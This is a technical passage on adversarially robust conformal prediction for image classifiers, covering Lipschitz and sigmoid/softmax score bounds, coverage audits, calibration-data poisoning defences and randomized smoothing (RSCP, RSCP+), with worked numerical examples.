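The condition s − L_n·L_s·ε ≤ q is the same as s ≤ q + L_n·L_s·ε. The defender can therefore raise the threshold once, after calibration, and then run ordinary conformal prediction on every new input. In the earlier photograph example, raising the threshold from 0.74 to 0.84 gives the same robust set.

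Another way to raise the threshold is to add the correction to every calibration score before taking the quantile. This leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the quantile rises by exactly the correction.

The correction lowers scores when applied to test points but raises them when applied to calibration points, so its direction is easy to get wrong. Massena and colleagues describe computing the robust threshold from the lowered scores. Taken literally, this would move the threshold from 0.74 to 0.64 and remove labels from the set. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, prove both versions with the correct signs, using a lower bound on each test score or an upper bound on each calibration score.

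Correcting at test time and correcting at calibration can return different sets when formal verification computes a separate bound around each input. Correcting at test time gives more fragile images larger allowances. Correcting at calibration gives all test images the same threshold, which depends on how fragile the calibration images were. With a global Lipschitz constant, every image has the same allowance, so both versions return the same sets.

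### The sigmoid score

Massena and colleagues use the score

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f(x)_y − b)/T),

where f(x)_y is the logit of label y and sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The bias b is the logit at which the score equals one half. The temperature T sets how gradually the score falls as the logit rises, and has nothing to do with the temperatures in the training losses.

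The slope of the sigmoid at u is sigmoid(u)·(1 − sigmoid(u)), which has a maximum of 1/4 at u = 0. Dividing the argument by T also divides the slope by T, so L_s = 1/(4T), and the correction in step 4 is L_n·ε/(4T).

This linear bound treats the sigmoid as if it had its steepest slope everywhere. A tighter bound follows from the fact that the score depends on a single logit and always falls as that logit rises. Within ε of the received input, the logit of y can be at most f(x′)_y + L_n·ε. The score there is therefore at least

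1 − sigmoid((f(x′)_y + L_n·ε − b)/T).

Massena and colleagues give this bound in an appendix and note that it requires no extra computation. It shifts the logit and then applies the sigmoid, so it follows the sigmoid's curve instead of a straight line.

The tighter bound also makes the sigmoid unnecessary. The threshold q is the score of one particular calibration example. Let t be the true-label logit of that example, so that q = 1 − sigmoid((t − b)/T). A label enters the robust set when

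1 − sigmoid((f(x′)_y + L_n·ε − b)/T) ≤ 1 − sigmoid((t − b)/T).

Because the sigmoid is strictly increasing, this inequality holds exactly when its arguments are in the opposite order. Multiplying by T and adding b then leaves

f(x′)_y ≥ t − L_n·ε.

The method reduces to lowering a logit threshold t by L_n·ε, and neither T nor b appears in the result. To find t, the defender sorts the true-label logits of the n calibration examples from largest to smallest and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th. Using the negative logit −f(x)_y as the score, with L_s = 1, gives the same rule.

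*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) proves that applying a non-decreasing transformation to the score does not change ordinary sets. With the tight bound, the same holds for robust sets when the transformation is the sigmoid, because the perturbation limit applies to the logit before the transformation.

Massena and colleagues list T and b as the two hyperparameters of lip-rcp. A defender who uses the tight bound does not need to tune either, or to set aside separate tuning data. Comparing logits directly also avoids rounding problems, because at a small temperature the scores of unlikely labels are so close to 1 that they round to the same value in low-precision arithmetic.

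In units of the score, the tight correction is large where the sigmoid is steep and small where it is flat. In logits it is always L_n·ε, so applying it at calibration gives the same sets as applying it at test time. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) proves a similar result for scores smoothed with random noise. Correcting those scores at calibration or at test time gives the same sets whenever the bound depends only on the score's value and the lower bound exactly undoes the upper bound.

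### A worked set

Suppose that calibration gives a threshold logit of t = 1.20, that L_n = 1, and that the defender wants protection up to ε = 0.25. The logits of a new image are 1.9, 1.1, 0.97, 0.4 and −0.2.

The ordinary set contains only the first label, because no other logit reaches 1.20. The robust threshold is 1.20 − 0.25 = 0.95, so the robust set contains the first three labels. The second and third are included because their logits on the clean image could have been as high as 1.35 and 1.22. The fourth label's logit could have been at most 0.65, so no permitted attack can have removed that label from the ordinary set.

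The same forward pass gives the set for every other radius. A label with a logit below t enters once ε reaches (t − f(x′)_y)/L_n. The second label enters at 0.10, the third at 0.23, the fourth at 0.80 and the fifth at 1.40. A defender who is unsure which radius to use can report these numbers alongside the set, but the coverage guarantee holds only for a radius fixed before seeing the image.

The linear bound can give a very different answer, depending on T and b:

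| Bound | T | b | Subtracted from each score | Lowest logit admitted | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | any | any | varies | 0.950 | 3 |
| Linear | 5 | 1.20 | 0.0125 | 0.950 | 3 |
| Linear | 5 | 3.20 | 0.0125 | 0.938 | 3 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.125 | 0.945 | 3 |
| Linear | 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.125 | 0.095 | 4 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 3.20 | 0.125 | no limit | 5 |
| Linear | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.625 | no limit | 5 |

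With b = 1.20, the threshold score q is exactly 0.5. At T = 0.5, the five scores are 0.198, 0.550, 0.613, 0.832 and 0.943. Subtracting 0.125 brings the second and third below 0.5 but leaves the fourth at 0.707, so the set is the same as with the tight bound. At T = 0.1, the correction is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. No score can exceed 1, so every corrected score is at most 0.375 and the set includes every label.

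The sigmoid has a different shape at T = 0.1, but the attacker is no stronger. Between logits of 0.95 and 1.20, the score changes by 0.122 at T = 0.5, and the linear bound is 0.125. At T = 0.1, the score changes by 0.424 over the same interval, but the linear bound is 0.625 because it applies the steep slope at the centre of the sigmoid to a region where the curve has already flattened. In general, the prediction set from the linear bound includes every label once L_n·ε/(4T) reaches 1 − q, which happens here at T = 0.125.

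A bias b far from t has a similar effect, because the threshold then lies on a flat part of the sigmoid, where a small change in the score corresponds to a large change in the logit. With T = 0.5 and b = 3.20, q is 0.982, and adding 0.125 takes it past 1. A large temperature makes the linear bound nearly exact for either bias in the table, because the sigmoid is then close to a straight line over the relevant range. Using the tight bound is simpler than raising the temperature, and it never admits more labels than the linear bound.

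### Why softmax needs a larger correction

Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with softmax, which divides e^(f(x)_y/T) by the sum of the same expression over all labels. The usual conformal score is one minus this probability. Unlike the sigmoid score, it depends on every logit, so an attacker can raise the true label's score both by lowering its logit and by raising the others. The conservative score therefore has to allow for the label's logit having been higher, and the others lower, before the attack.

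Let p_y be the softmax probability of label y. Raising the logit of y by a small amount h increases p_y by about p_y(1 − p_y)·h/T. Lowering the logit of a rival j by h increases p_y by about p_y·p_j·h/T. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so lowering all their logits by h has the same effect as raising the logit of y by h. Making both changes doubles the effect, so the largest possible slope is twice that of the sigmoid.

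*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that this doubling is exact. Softmax with temperature T has a Lipschitz constant of 1/(2T) in every ℓp norm with p at least 1, and no smaller constant is valid. The ℓ∞ version fits the networks of Massena and colleagues, which limit each logit separately. Nair points out that many papers assume a constant of 1 and that one reports 1/4. Using 1 would make the linear correction at T = 1 twice as large as necessary. A defender who used 1/4 for a softmax score would subtract too little and lose the guarantee.

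Softmax also has a tighter bound. The probability of y rises with its own logit and falls with every other, so if each logit can change by at most L_n·ε, the probability is highest when the logit of y rises by L_n·ε and every other logit falls by the same amount. Massena and colleagues compute the bound this way. In the worked example with T = 1, the label with logit 1.1 has a softmax probability of 0.205. Raising only that logit by 0.25 increases the probability to 0.249, and also lowering every other logit by 0.25 increases it to 0.299.

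Rewriting the corner bound in terms of odds allows a direct comparison with the sigmoid. The odds p_y/(1 − p_y) grow by a factor of e^(2·L_n·ε/T) at the corner. Taking logarithms and multiplying by T turns the softmax rule into a threshold on

f(x)_y − T · log Σ_{j≠y} e^(f(x)_j/T),

a smoothed version of the margin between label y and its rivals. The defender lowers this threshold by 2·L_n·ε. The temperature does not drop out this time, because it decides how much weight the weaker rivals have in the sum.

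Doubling the correction may not enlarge the sets, because these margins can also be further apart than the logits. With two classes, the gap between the labels' margins is exactly twice the gap between their logits, which offsets the doubling. With more classes, this offset mostly disappears for labels near the threshold. In the worked example at T = 1, the third and fourth labels are 0.57 apart in logits and only 0.66 apart in margins, while the correction grows from 0.25 to 0.50.

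The corner is also pessimistic, because reaching it requires one perturbation to move the logit of y up and every other logit down, all at the maximum rate. In a network whose last layer is linear with rows of length 1, this is possible only if every other row points in exactly the opposite direction to the row of y. With three or more classes, this cannot hold for every label y at once.

A bound on the whole logit vector rules out the worst of these cases. If the vector is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, the smoothed margin changes by at most √2·L·ε, because its gradient with respect to the logits has length at most √2. Brau and colleagues use the same bound for the difference between two logits. In the example, it would reduce the correction from 0.50 to about 0.35, which is still larger than the 0.25 required for the sigmoid score. This smaller correction is not available for networks that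 only bound each logit separately.

Massena and colleagues compared the two scores on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target. For the robust test, they used a 25-million-parameter, 1-Lipschitz version of VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers. For the test without an attack, they used an ordinary ResNet50.

| CIFAR-10 test | Softmax: labels per set | Softmax: coverage | Sigmoid: labels per set | Sigmoid: coverage |
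|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets, ResNet50 | 1.088 | 90.04% | 1.144 | 90.28% |
| Robust sets at ε = 0.03, 1-Lipschitz VGG | 2.38 | 95.6% | 1.72 | 94.9% |

Without a correction, the sigmoid sets are about 5% larger. This is plausible because the sigmoid score ignores the other labels. A logit of 1.1 is strong evidence for a label when every other logit is 0 but weak evidence when another is 3, and only softmax reflects the difference. Ordinary cross-entropy training adds to the problem because it does not fix the absolute level of the logits, which the sigmoid score depends on. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the loss.

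With the correction, the order reverses and the softmax sets are 38% larger than the sigmoid sets. The sigmoid's smaller allowance apparently outweighs the lost information about rival classes. However, the two tests used different networks, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the correction. The sigmoid's advantage may also be specific to Lipschitz bounds. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, who bound scores by random sampling, found that softmax probabilities gave smaller sets than raw logits at every radius they tested on CIFAR-10.

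### Coverage above the target

All the robust sets in the table cover the true label more often than the 90% target. Massena and colleagues describe no attack in these tests, so the figures appear to be for clean images. On those images, a robust set contains all the labels in the ordinary set plus those the correction adds, which sometimes include the true one.

For the logit rule, it is possible to say exactly how often. Apart from the overshoot of at most 1/(n+1) that ordinary sets also have when there are no ties, coverage on clean inputs is

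1 − α + P(t − L_n·ε ≤ f(X)_Y < t).

The excess is the share of inputs whose true-label logit is below the threshold by at most L_n·ε. Yan and colleagues derive a general approximation for small corrections, in which the excess equals the correction times the slope of the scores' cumulative distribution at the threshold. If many true labels score near the threshold, even a small radius raises coverage considerably.

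The defender can predict the excess coverage from the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, t is the 901st largest true-label logit. If 40 of the 99 smaller logits lie within L_n·ε of t, the robust sets should cover roughly 94% of clean inputs. If coverage on clean test images is much higher than predicted, the code is probably using a looser bound than necessary. In the extreme case, the linear bound at too small a temperature puts every label in every set, which gives 100% coverage.

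On ImageNet at ε = 0.02, Massena and colleagues report coverage of 97.4%. Ordinary sets would miss the true label for about 10% of the images, so the correction recovers nearly three quarters of the missed labels. This suggests that many true labels were only just outside the ordinary sets. Many wrong labels may be equally close to the threshold, and the correction adds those too.

Some of the excess may be necessary. Suppose a network's coverage on clean images is 95%. If an attacker could always lower the true label's logit by the full L_n·ε, coverage under the worst attack would be exactly 90%, and a smaller correction would break the guarantee. But nearly all of the correction would be unnecessary if the logits hardly moved under any permitted attack, because coverage under attack would then stay near 95%.

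The excess coverage on clean images is therefore an upper limit on the slack, which is the coverage above the target that would remain under the worst permitted attack. Attacking the test images can lower this limit. If the target is 90% and coverage is 95% on clean images but 92% under a strong attack, at least three of the five extra points are needed. The other two may be slack, or a better attack might remove them.

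Comparisons on the same network are more informative. At ε = 0.03 on one CIFAR-10 network, coverage was 92.83% with lip-rcp and 94.60% with a method based on random sampling, which suggests that the Lipschitz bound was tighter. But set size is a better measure of the correction's drawback, because coverage reflects only how often the sets include the true label and can't exceed 100%, while the number of wrong labels can keep growing. In the comparison of scores above, softmax and sigmoid differ by only 0.7 points in coverage but by 38% in set size.

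Reducing the excess safely requires a tighter bound or a different network. Yan and colleagues reduce it for randomized smoothing by reshaping the score before averaging over the noise, which flattens the distribution near the threshold. But for lip-rcp with the tight bound, an increasing transformation of a single logit leaves the sets unchanged. The defender can instead certify a smaller L_n for the same weights, or train the network for wider margins so that fewer true labels fall just below the threshold. Lowering q until clean coverage returns to 90% would cancel the correction and bring back the ordinary sets.

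## Auditing ordinary sets and protecting the calibration data

A defender can keep the ordinary prediction sets instead of enlarging them, and certify how far an attack can lower their coverage. If a procedure with a 90% target provably keeps at least 82% coverage under every permitted attack, some users will prefer it to larger sets that keep the full 90%. Massena and colleagues derive such a certificate and compute it with the Lipschitz bound. They also use the bound against an attacker who tampers with the calibration data instead of the test input.

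### Two sets that bracket every attack

The correction for robust sets depends on how low a score could have been before an attack. An audit also needs the opposite limit, which is how high an attack could push the score. For a clean input x, the restrictive set contains the labels that no permitted attack can remove from the ordinary set:

{y : s(z, y) ≤ q for every z within ε of x}.

The conservative set contains every label that the ordinary set could include after some permitted attack:

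{y : s(z, y) ≤ q for at least one z within ε of x}.

For any input x′ the attacker sends, the ordinary set C(x′) contains the restrictive set and lies inside the conservative set. Coverage under attack is therefore at least the restrictive set's coverage and at most the conservative set's.

With the logit rule, a label belongs to the restrictive set if f(x)_y ≥ t + L_n·ε and to the conservative set if f(x)_y ≥ t − L_n·ε. The Lipschitz restrictive set may be smaller than the exact one, and the Lipschitz conservative set may be larger, so they still bound the coverage from below and above. Robust sets use the same conservative rule, but the audit applies it around clean evaluation images rather than inputs that may already be under attack.

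In the worked example, t = 1.20, L_n = 1, ε = 0.25 and the logits are 1.9, 1.1, 0.97, 0.4 and −0.2. The restrictive set has a threshold of 1.45 and contains only the first label, while the conservative set has a threshold of 0.95 and contains the first three. Under any permitted attack, the ordinary set keeps the first label, may gain the second and third, and cannot gain the other two. If the first logit were 1.30, the restrictive set would be empty, because an attack might lower that logit to 1.05, which is below t.

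An attack can therefore reduce coverage by at most the share of inputs whose true-label logit lies between t and t + L_n·ε. If the defender lowers the deployed threshold by L_n·ε, the restrictive threshold moves back to t and the guaranteed coverage returns to 90%. This produces the robust set from the previous section.

### The audit procedure

The true coverage of the restrictive and conservative sets is unknown, so the defender has to estimate it from labelled data:

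1. Calibrate as usual and fix the threshold t.
2. Collect m labelled examples that played no part in training or calibration. They must be independent draws from the distribution that the deployed classifier will face.
3. Run each example through the network once and record the logit of its true label. For a radius ε, the share of logits at or above t + L_n·ε is the empirical restrictive coverage, and the share at or above t − L_n·ε is the empirical conservative coverage.
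4. Choose a failure probability δ, set δ′ = δ/(2m − 2), and replace the two shares with binomial confidence limits at level δ′.

For the limits in step 4, let F_{m,p}(j) be the probability of at most j heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If j evaluation examples have a true label outside the restrictive set, the highest plausible miss rate is the largest p for which F_{m,p}(j) ≥ δ′, and the certified floor on coverage is one minus that p. The ceiling is the largest p for which F_{m,p}(c) ≥ δ′, where c is the number of examples whose true label is inside the conservative set. Because F falls as p rises, a binary search finds both values quickly.

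Suppose m = 5,000, δ = 10⁻⁴ and the empirical restrictive coverage is 85%. Then j = 750 and δ′ is about 10⁻⁸. The largest p that satisfies the condition is about 0.180, so the certified floor is about 82.0%. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that does not use the binomial distribution, would give only 80.7% at the same δ′.

Most of the three-point loss comes from the size of the evaluation set. With 500 examples and the same 85%, the floor would be about 75%. The confidence level matters less, since raising δ from 0.01% to 5% would raise the original floor only to about 82.7%. A defender who needed the floor at one radius, chosen in advance, could use δ′ = δ and certify about 83%.

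Covering every radius therefore loosens the bounds by about one percentage point. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds hold for all radii and all attacks at once, so the defender can plot the floor against the radius before choosing which radius to quote. The guarantee for robust sets does not allow this.

The audit also applies to the particular threshold in use, so it would reveal an unlucky calibration draw that left the deployed classifier below its target. A defender can also audit each class separately, but the smaller samples lower the floors, and joint bounds for ten classes require dividing δ by ten.

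### Why one correction covers every radius

At a single radius, each evaluation example is either covered by its restrictive set or not. The number of misses follows a binomial distribution, so the lower limit fails with probability at most δ′. But there are infinitely many radii, so adding up their failure probabilities would give no useful bound.

Massena and colleagues solve this by checking a finite number of radii. For the restrictive set, they choose the m − 1 radii at which its true miss rate reaches 1/m, 2/m and so on. The conservative set has its own m − 1 radii. Each check has a failure probability of δ/(2m − 2), so the total is at most δ. True coverage changes by at most 1/m between neighbouring radii. Since coverage and its confidence limit both move in only one direction as the radius grows, the bound can be wrong by at most 1/m between the checked radii. The proof assumes that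 the score is continuous and that the input space is closed and convex. These assumptions hold for Lipschitz networks on ordinary image data.

This argument gives a floor of the binomial limit minus 1/m and a ceiling of the binomial limit plus 1/m. The main theorem combines the two appendix theorems but omits their 1/m terms, so the published proof supports only the version that includes them. The omission changes each bound by 0.02 percentage points for 5,000 evaluation examples and 0.2 points for 500.

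Choosing the radii from the evaluation data removes the extra term. For each example, the true label stays in the restrictive set up to the radius

r_i = (f(x_i)_{y_i} − t)/L_n.

Empirical restrictive coverage changes only at the m radii r_i, and true coverage cannot increase as the radius grows. The floor is therefore valid everywhere if it is valid at each r_i. It fails at the k-th largest r_i only if at least k examples have radii in a range whose probability is no greater than the floor for k covered examples. By the binomial limit, this happens with probability at most δ′. The same reasoning applies to the ceiling, so there are 2m possible failures.

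A defender can thus use the simpler form, δ′ = δ/(2m) without the 1/m term, which gives the same 82.0% in the example. The main theorem also omits the 1/m term but keeps δ/(2m − 2). This is nearly right, because the total failure probability is then at most δ·m/(m − 1), or 0.010002% for m = 5,000 and δ = 0.01%.

### Audits of image classifiers

Massena and colleagues audited CIFAR-10 classifiers with 3,000 calibration and 5,000 evaluation images, at δ = 10⁻⁴. They repeated the audit on 20 random pairs of disjoint calibration and evaluation sets. They compared the Lipschitz bound with CROWN, a formal verification method that computes a guaranteed range for each logit. The lower ends of these ranges give the restrictive set, and the upper ends give the conservative set.

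The Lipschitz audit gave less pessimistic bounds than CROWN, but the two methods used different networks. CROWN needed a model designed for verification, while the Lipschitz audit used a larger 1-Lipschitz network trained for wide margins. Part of the difference may therefore come from the 1-Lipschitz network's actual coverage falling less under attack, rather than from tighter bounds on that coverage. Massena and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of scaling verification to larger networks.

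On CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, Massena and colleagues could compute the bounds only for 1-Lipschitz networks. The ImageNet audit used 15,000 calibration and 35,000 evaluation images. With that many evaluation images, an empirical restrictive coverage of 85% would give a floor of about 83.8%, so allowing for sampling error would lower the figure by about 1.2 points. They conclude that auditing a robust network preserves the small, informative sets of ordinary conformal prediction while limiting the error under attack.

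The audit is much less useful for an unconstrained network. If the bound were as loose as in the earlier ten-layer example, nearly all restrictive sets would be empty and the coverage floor would be close to zero, even if coverage under real attacks were much higher. As with robust sets, attacking the evaluation images shows how pessimistic the certificate could be.

### An error in an earlier guarantee

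Gendler and colleagues proposed a floor of this kind in 2022, and theirs needs no evaluation data. Let M be the most an attack can raise a score. If the true label's clean score is at most q − M, no permitted attack can remove that label from the ordinary set. If J of the calibration scores are at or below q − M, Theorem 2 of the paper states that coverage under attack is at least τ = J/(n+1).

Massena and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The proof uses the counting argument behind conformal prediction, which says that a new score is at or below the j-th smallest calibration score with probability at least j/(n+1). That holds when j is fixed in advance, but here j is the count J, which depends on the calibration scores. Coverage in the theorem is an average over all calibration draws, so it is a single number, while τ changes from one draw to the next and can exceed that coverage.

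A small example shows the problem. Suppose true-label scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, n = 19, α = 0.1, and the attacker adds 0.2 to the true label's score on every test input. The threshold is the 18th smallest calibration score, which averages 0.90, so coverage under attack is 70%. J averages about 13. But in roughly a quarter of calibration draws, J is 15 or more, and the theorem then guarantees coverage of at least 75%.

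Interpreting τ as a floor for one calibration draw does not help. If q is exactly 0.90, coverage for that draw is 70%, and J can still be 15. More calibration data makes the overestimates smaller but does not remove them.

The formula is still a reasonable estimate, because the average of τ over calibration draws never exceeds the coverage τ is supposed to bound. Each calibration score counted in J also helped to determine q, and a low one can pull q down slightly, whereas a test score has no effect on q. However, a defender has only one calibration set and cannot tell whether the τ computed from it is too high.

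Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) generalized this floor by replacing the constant M with a separate bound for each example. They too compute the guaranteed level from the calibration scores and then apply the fixed-level argument to it, so their proof has the same gap. On CIFAR-10, the separate bounds give a higher floor than the constant one, but because of this gap both floors are estimates. The gap does not affect the robust prediction sets in either paper, because the user fixes their level before calibration.

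Fresh evaluation data solves the problem because the threshold is already fixed when the defender counts the misses. However, the defender has to set aside more labelled examples.

Another option is to use a floor that does not depend on the data at all. In their 2025 paper on single-sample certification, Zargarbashi and colleagues add random Gaussian noise once to every calibration and test input and then run ordinary conformal prediction. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, coverage under an ℓ2 attack of radius ε is at least

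Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a 90% target, ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.5, the floor is 84.9%. It works with any classifier and needs no evaluation set. However, it holds only on average over the calibration data and the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it, and a classifier that copes badly with noisy images will return large sets.

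### Tampering with calibration inputs

So far we have assumed that the calibration data is clean. In a poisoning attack on calibration inputs, the attacker can change up to k inputs, each by at most ε, but not their labels. The attacker can reduce coverage by making hard calibration images look easy. This lowers their scores and therefore the threshold, so the prediction sets for clean test images become too small.

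The defender sees only the altered data, so Zargarbashi and colleagues work out how far the clean threshold could have been from the observed one and use the most cautious value. For non-conformity scores, this is the highest threshold the clean data could have produced. Every set it gives contains the set the clean threshold would have given, so coverage remains at least 1 − α.

A Lipschitz bound simplifies the search because no score can have moved by more than Δ = L_n·L_s·ε. Let r = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ be the rank of the threshold and S_(j) the j-th smallest observed score, so that q = S_(r). The defender can then find the highest possible threshold greedily:

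1. Raise the score at rank r by Δ and sort the scores again.
2. If the example now at rank r has not been raised yet, raise it by Δ as well.
3. Stop after k examples, or as soon as rank r belongs to an example that has already moved. The score at rank r is the new threshold.

Massena and colleagues use a short program of this kind. Since Δ is the same for every example, the result also has a closed form:

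q⁺ = min(S_(r+k), S_(r) + Δ).

The first term applies because moving k scores can shift the threshold by at most k places in the sorted list. The second applies because no score rises by more than Δ, so the score at rank r cannot rise by more than Δ either. If r + k is greater than n, only the second term remains. With the tight logit rule, the corresponding threshold is the larger of t − L_n·ε and the (r+k)-th largest true-label logit.

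Zargarbashi and colleagues bound the scores by random sampling, so their limits differ between examples. They find the threshold with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and report solving it in a few minutes. But sorting is enough here too. The first term stays the same, and the second becomes the r-th smallest of the examples' upper limits.

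Massena and colleagues tested the Lipschitz version on CIFAR-10 with 4,750 calibration images, a 90% target and ε = 0.25, repeating each test with ten random calibration sets. Without an attack, the mean set size was 2.069. Protection against six altered images raised it to 2.070, a change far smaller than the variation between calibration sets. Protection against 50 raised it to 2.187, an increase of 5.7%. Mean coverage was 89.8% with protection against six altered images and 90.9% with protection against 50. The 89.8% figure falls short of the target by less than the standard deviation between calibration sets, which was 0.85 points.

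These drawbacks are small mainly because k is small compared with the calibration set. Moving the threshold by 50 places out of 4,751 raises the coverage target by about 1.05 points, to nearly the measured 90.9%. This suggests that the limit on the number of altered images determined the threshold and that the Lipschitz bound contributed little. If so, the same threshold would protect against an attacker who replaced all 50 images outright.

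The counting argument also applies when the defender takes no precautions. Altering k of the n calibration examples can then bring average coverage at most k/(n+1) below the guaranteed level. That is about one percentage point for 50 altered examples out of 4,750, but almost ten for 10 out of 100.

The limit on each score matters when the attacker can alter many images. If every calibration input may have changed, the counting argument no longer helps, and the threshold must rise by the full Δ, the same correction that protects against attacks on test inputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zargarbashi and colleagues, protecting against three altered calibration inputs gave sets of about 1.8 labels at radii of both 0.12 and 0.25. When the attacker could alter all of them, the sets grew to 3.17 of the ten labels at radius 0.12 and 7.32 at radius 0.25.

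A defender who expects attacks on both calibration and test data can combine the two corrections. The calibration correction gives a threshold at least as conservative as the clean one, and the test correction then allows for changes to the test input. Both corrections admit more labels, so the combined sets are larger than those from either correction alone.

An audit needs no correction for poisoned calibration data, because it measures the coverage of whatever threshold the defender chose. It does need clean evaluation data, but if up to k evaluation examples may be corrupted, the defender can subtract k from the number of examples covered by their restrictive sets before computing the floor.

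### Changed labels and training data

The Lipschitz bound does not help when the attacker changes calibration labels. It limits how much one label's score can differ between nearby inputs, but changing a label replaces its score with another label's score at the same input, and the two can be far apart. In the photograph example at the start, changing the label from wolf to cat would lower the calibration score from 0.97 to 0.45.

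But the defender knows the image and can compute its score under every label. The upper limit for each example is then its highest score over all labels, and the closed form for unequal limits applies. For most images, the least likely label has a score close to the maximum possible score, so the defender will usually just move the threshold up by k places.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also solve this case with a mixed-integer program. In their CIFAR-10 tests, changing one label lowered the coverage of ordinary sets from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two lowered it to 85.9%. A single label had such a large effect because the calibration sets were small. With protection, coverage under attack was 90.0% for one changed label and 90.1% for two, while the average set size on clean data rose from 1.41 labels to 1.58 and 1.62, respectively. Massena and colleagues note that the defence also works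 for Lipschitz networks.

The coverage guarantee holds even if an attacker tampers with the training data, as long as the calibration data remains clean, because the theorem applies to any classifier fixed before calibration. A network that satisfies a Lipschitz bound by construction also still satisfies it. But tampering can make the classifier less accurate and the prediction sets larger. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) therefore sets a stricter standard that applies to each prediction set separately and covers attacks on both training and calibration data. A set is coverage reliable if the attacker cannot remove any label from it, and size reliable if the attacker cannot add one. A Lipschitz constant cannot establish either property against training attacks, because it limits how the output changes with the input, not how retraining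 on altered data changes the weights.

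## How sampling and formal verification bound the same score

Lip-rcp gives small sets only for networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing and formal verification can bound the scores of networks trained without this constraint.

### Smoothing makes any score Lipschitz

Let s(x, y) be any non-conformity score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the predicted probability of y. The smoothed score g(x, y) is the average of s(x + ε, y) over Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

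An attack that moves x by ε also moves the cloud of noisy copies by ε. On a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the noise typically has length 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, which is over a hundred times the length of an attack with ε = 0.25. The clouds before and after the attack therefore overlap heavily, so the average scores over the two clouds cannot be far apart.

The exact limit comes from looking for the worst possible score function. Suppose the average over the original cloud is p. Among all functions with values between 0 and 1 and that average, the one that gains most from the shift has its high values where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. For Gaussian noise, these are the points beyond a plane perpendicular to the shift. The worst function is therefore 1 beyond the plane and 0 before it, and the shift raises its average from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). No other score function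 can gain more, so

|Φ⁻¹(g(x′, y)) − Φ⁻¹(g(x, y))| ≤ ε/σ.

Applying the inverse normal distribution function to the smoothed score makes it 1/σ-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm for any network, so averaging gives an arbitrary network the kind of Lipschitz bound that a constrained network has by design. On this transformed scale, the correction is the same for every image and label, as it is for logits in lip-rcp.

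With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125, the correction ε/σ is 0.5. A smoothed score of 0.70 on the received input could have been as low as 0.51 before the attack, and a score of 0.95 could have been as low as 0.87.

More noise makes the correction smaller, since the constant is 4 at σ = 0.25 and 2 at σ = 0.5. But more noise also hides detail from the classifier and brings the scores of different labels closer together. In experiments by Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024), weaker noise gave smaller sets at small radii, but those sets grew faster as the radius increased. Defenders usually train the network on noisy images so that it classifies them more accurately.

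### Estimating the average

Gendler and colleagues used this property in the first robust conformal method, randomized smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). RSCP uses Φ⁻¹(g) as the score, calibrates as usual and raises the threshold by ε/σ. The base score only has to lie between 0 and 1, so RSCP can use the score that adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked at or above y. That score has no finite Lipschitz constant, so lip-rcp cannot use it.

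Nobody can compute the average exactly for a realistic network, so RSCP estimates it by Monte Carlo sampling, in which the defender runs noisy copies of the input through the model. RSCP treats this estimate as exact, so its coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. This problem is separate from the flawed coverage floor in the same paper.

Yan and colleagues explain why adding an error bar to each calibration score is a poor fix. The threshold depends on every calibration example, so all the error bars must hold at once. With 10,000 examples and independent error bars that each hold with probability 0.999, the probability that they all hold is only about 0.00005.

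RSCP+ uses the estimate itself as the score. The noise has the same distribution for every image, so the estimates are still exchangeable and ordinary calibration is valid. The defender then only needs to bound how far an attack can move the estimate for the true label of one test image. The estimate is within some error b of the true average on both the clean and the attacked image, and the attack moves the true average by at most ε/σ on the transformed scale.

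Hoeffding's inequality gives b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for N samples, where β is the probability that one of these error limits fails. Since two can fail, RSCP+ calibrates at 1 − α + 2β. If q is the resulting threshold and ĝ the estimate, a label enters the set when

ĝ(x′, y) − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ).

Yan and colleagues used β = 0.001, 256 samples, and radii with ε/σ = 0.5. The table below applies their formula to a threshold of q = 0.60, with one minus the predicted probability as the base score.

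| Samples per image | Error b | Highest estimate admitted | Lowest average probability admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.774 | 22.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.826 | 17.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.876 | 12.4% |
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.974 | 2.6% |

The attack is the same in every row, so the sampling correction alone lowers the threshold from 22.6% to 2.6%. With 256 samples, the prediction set includes every label once q exceeds about 0.64. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, plain RSCP+ returned every label on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Halving b requires four times as many samples.

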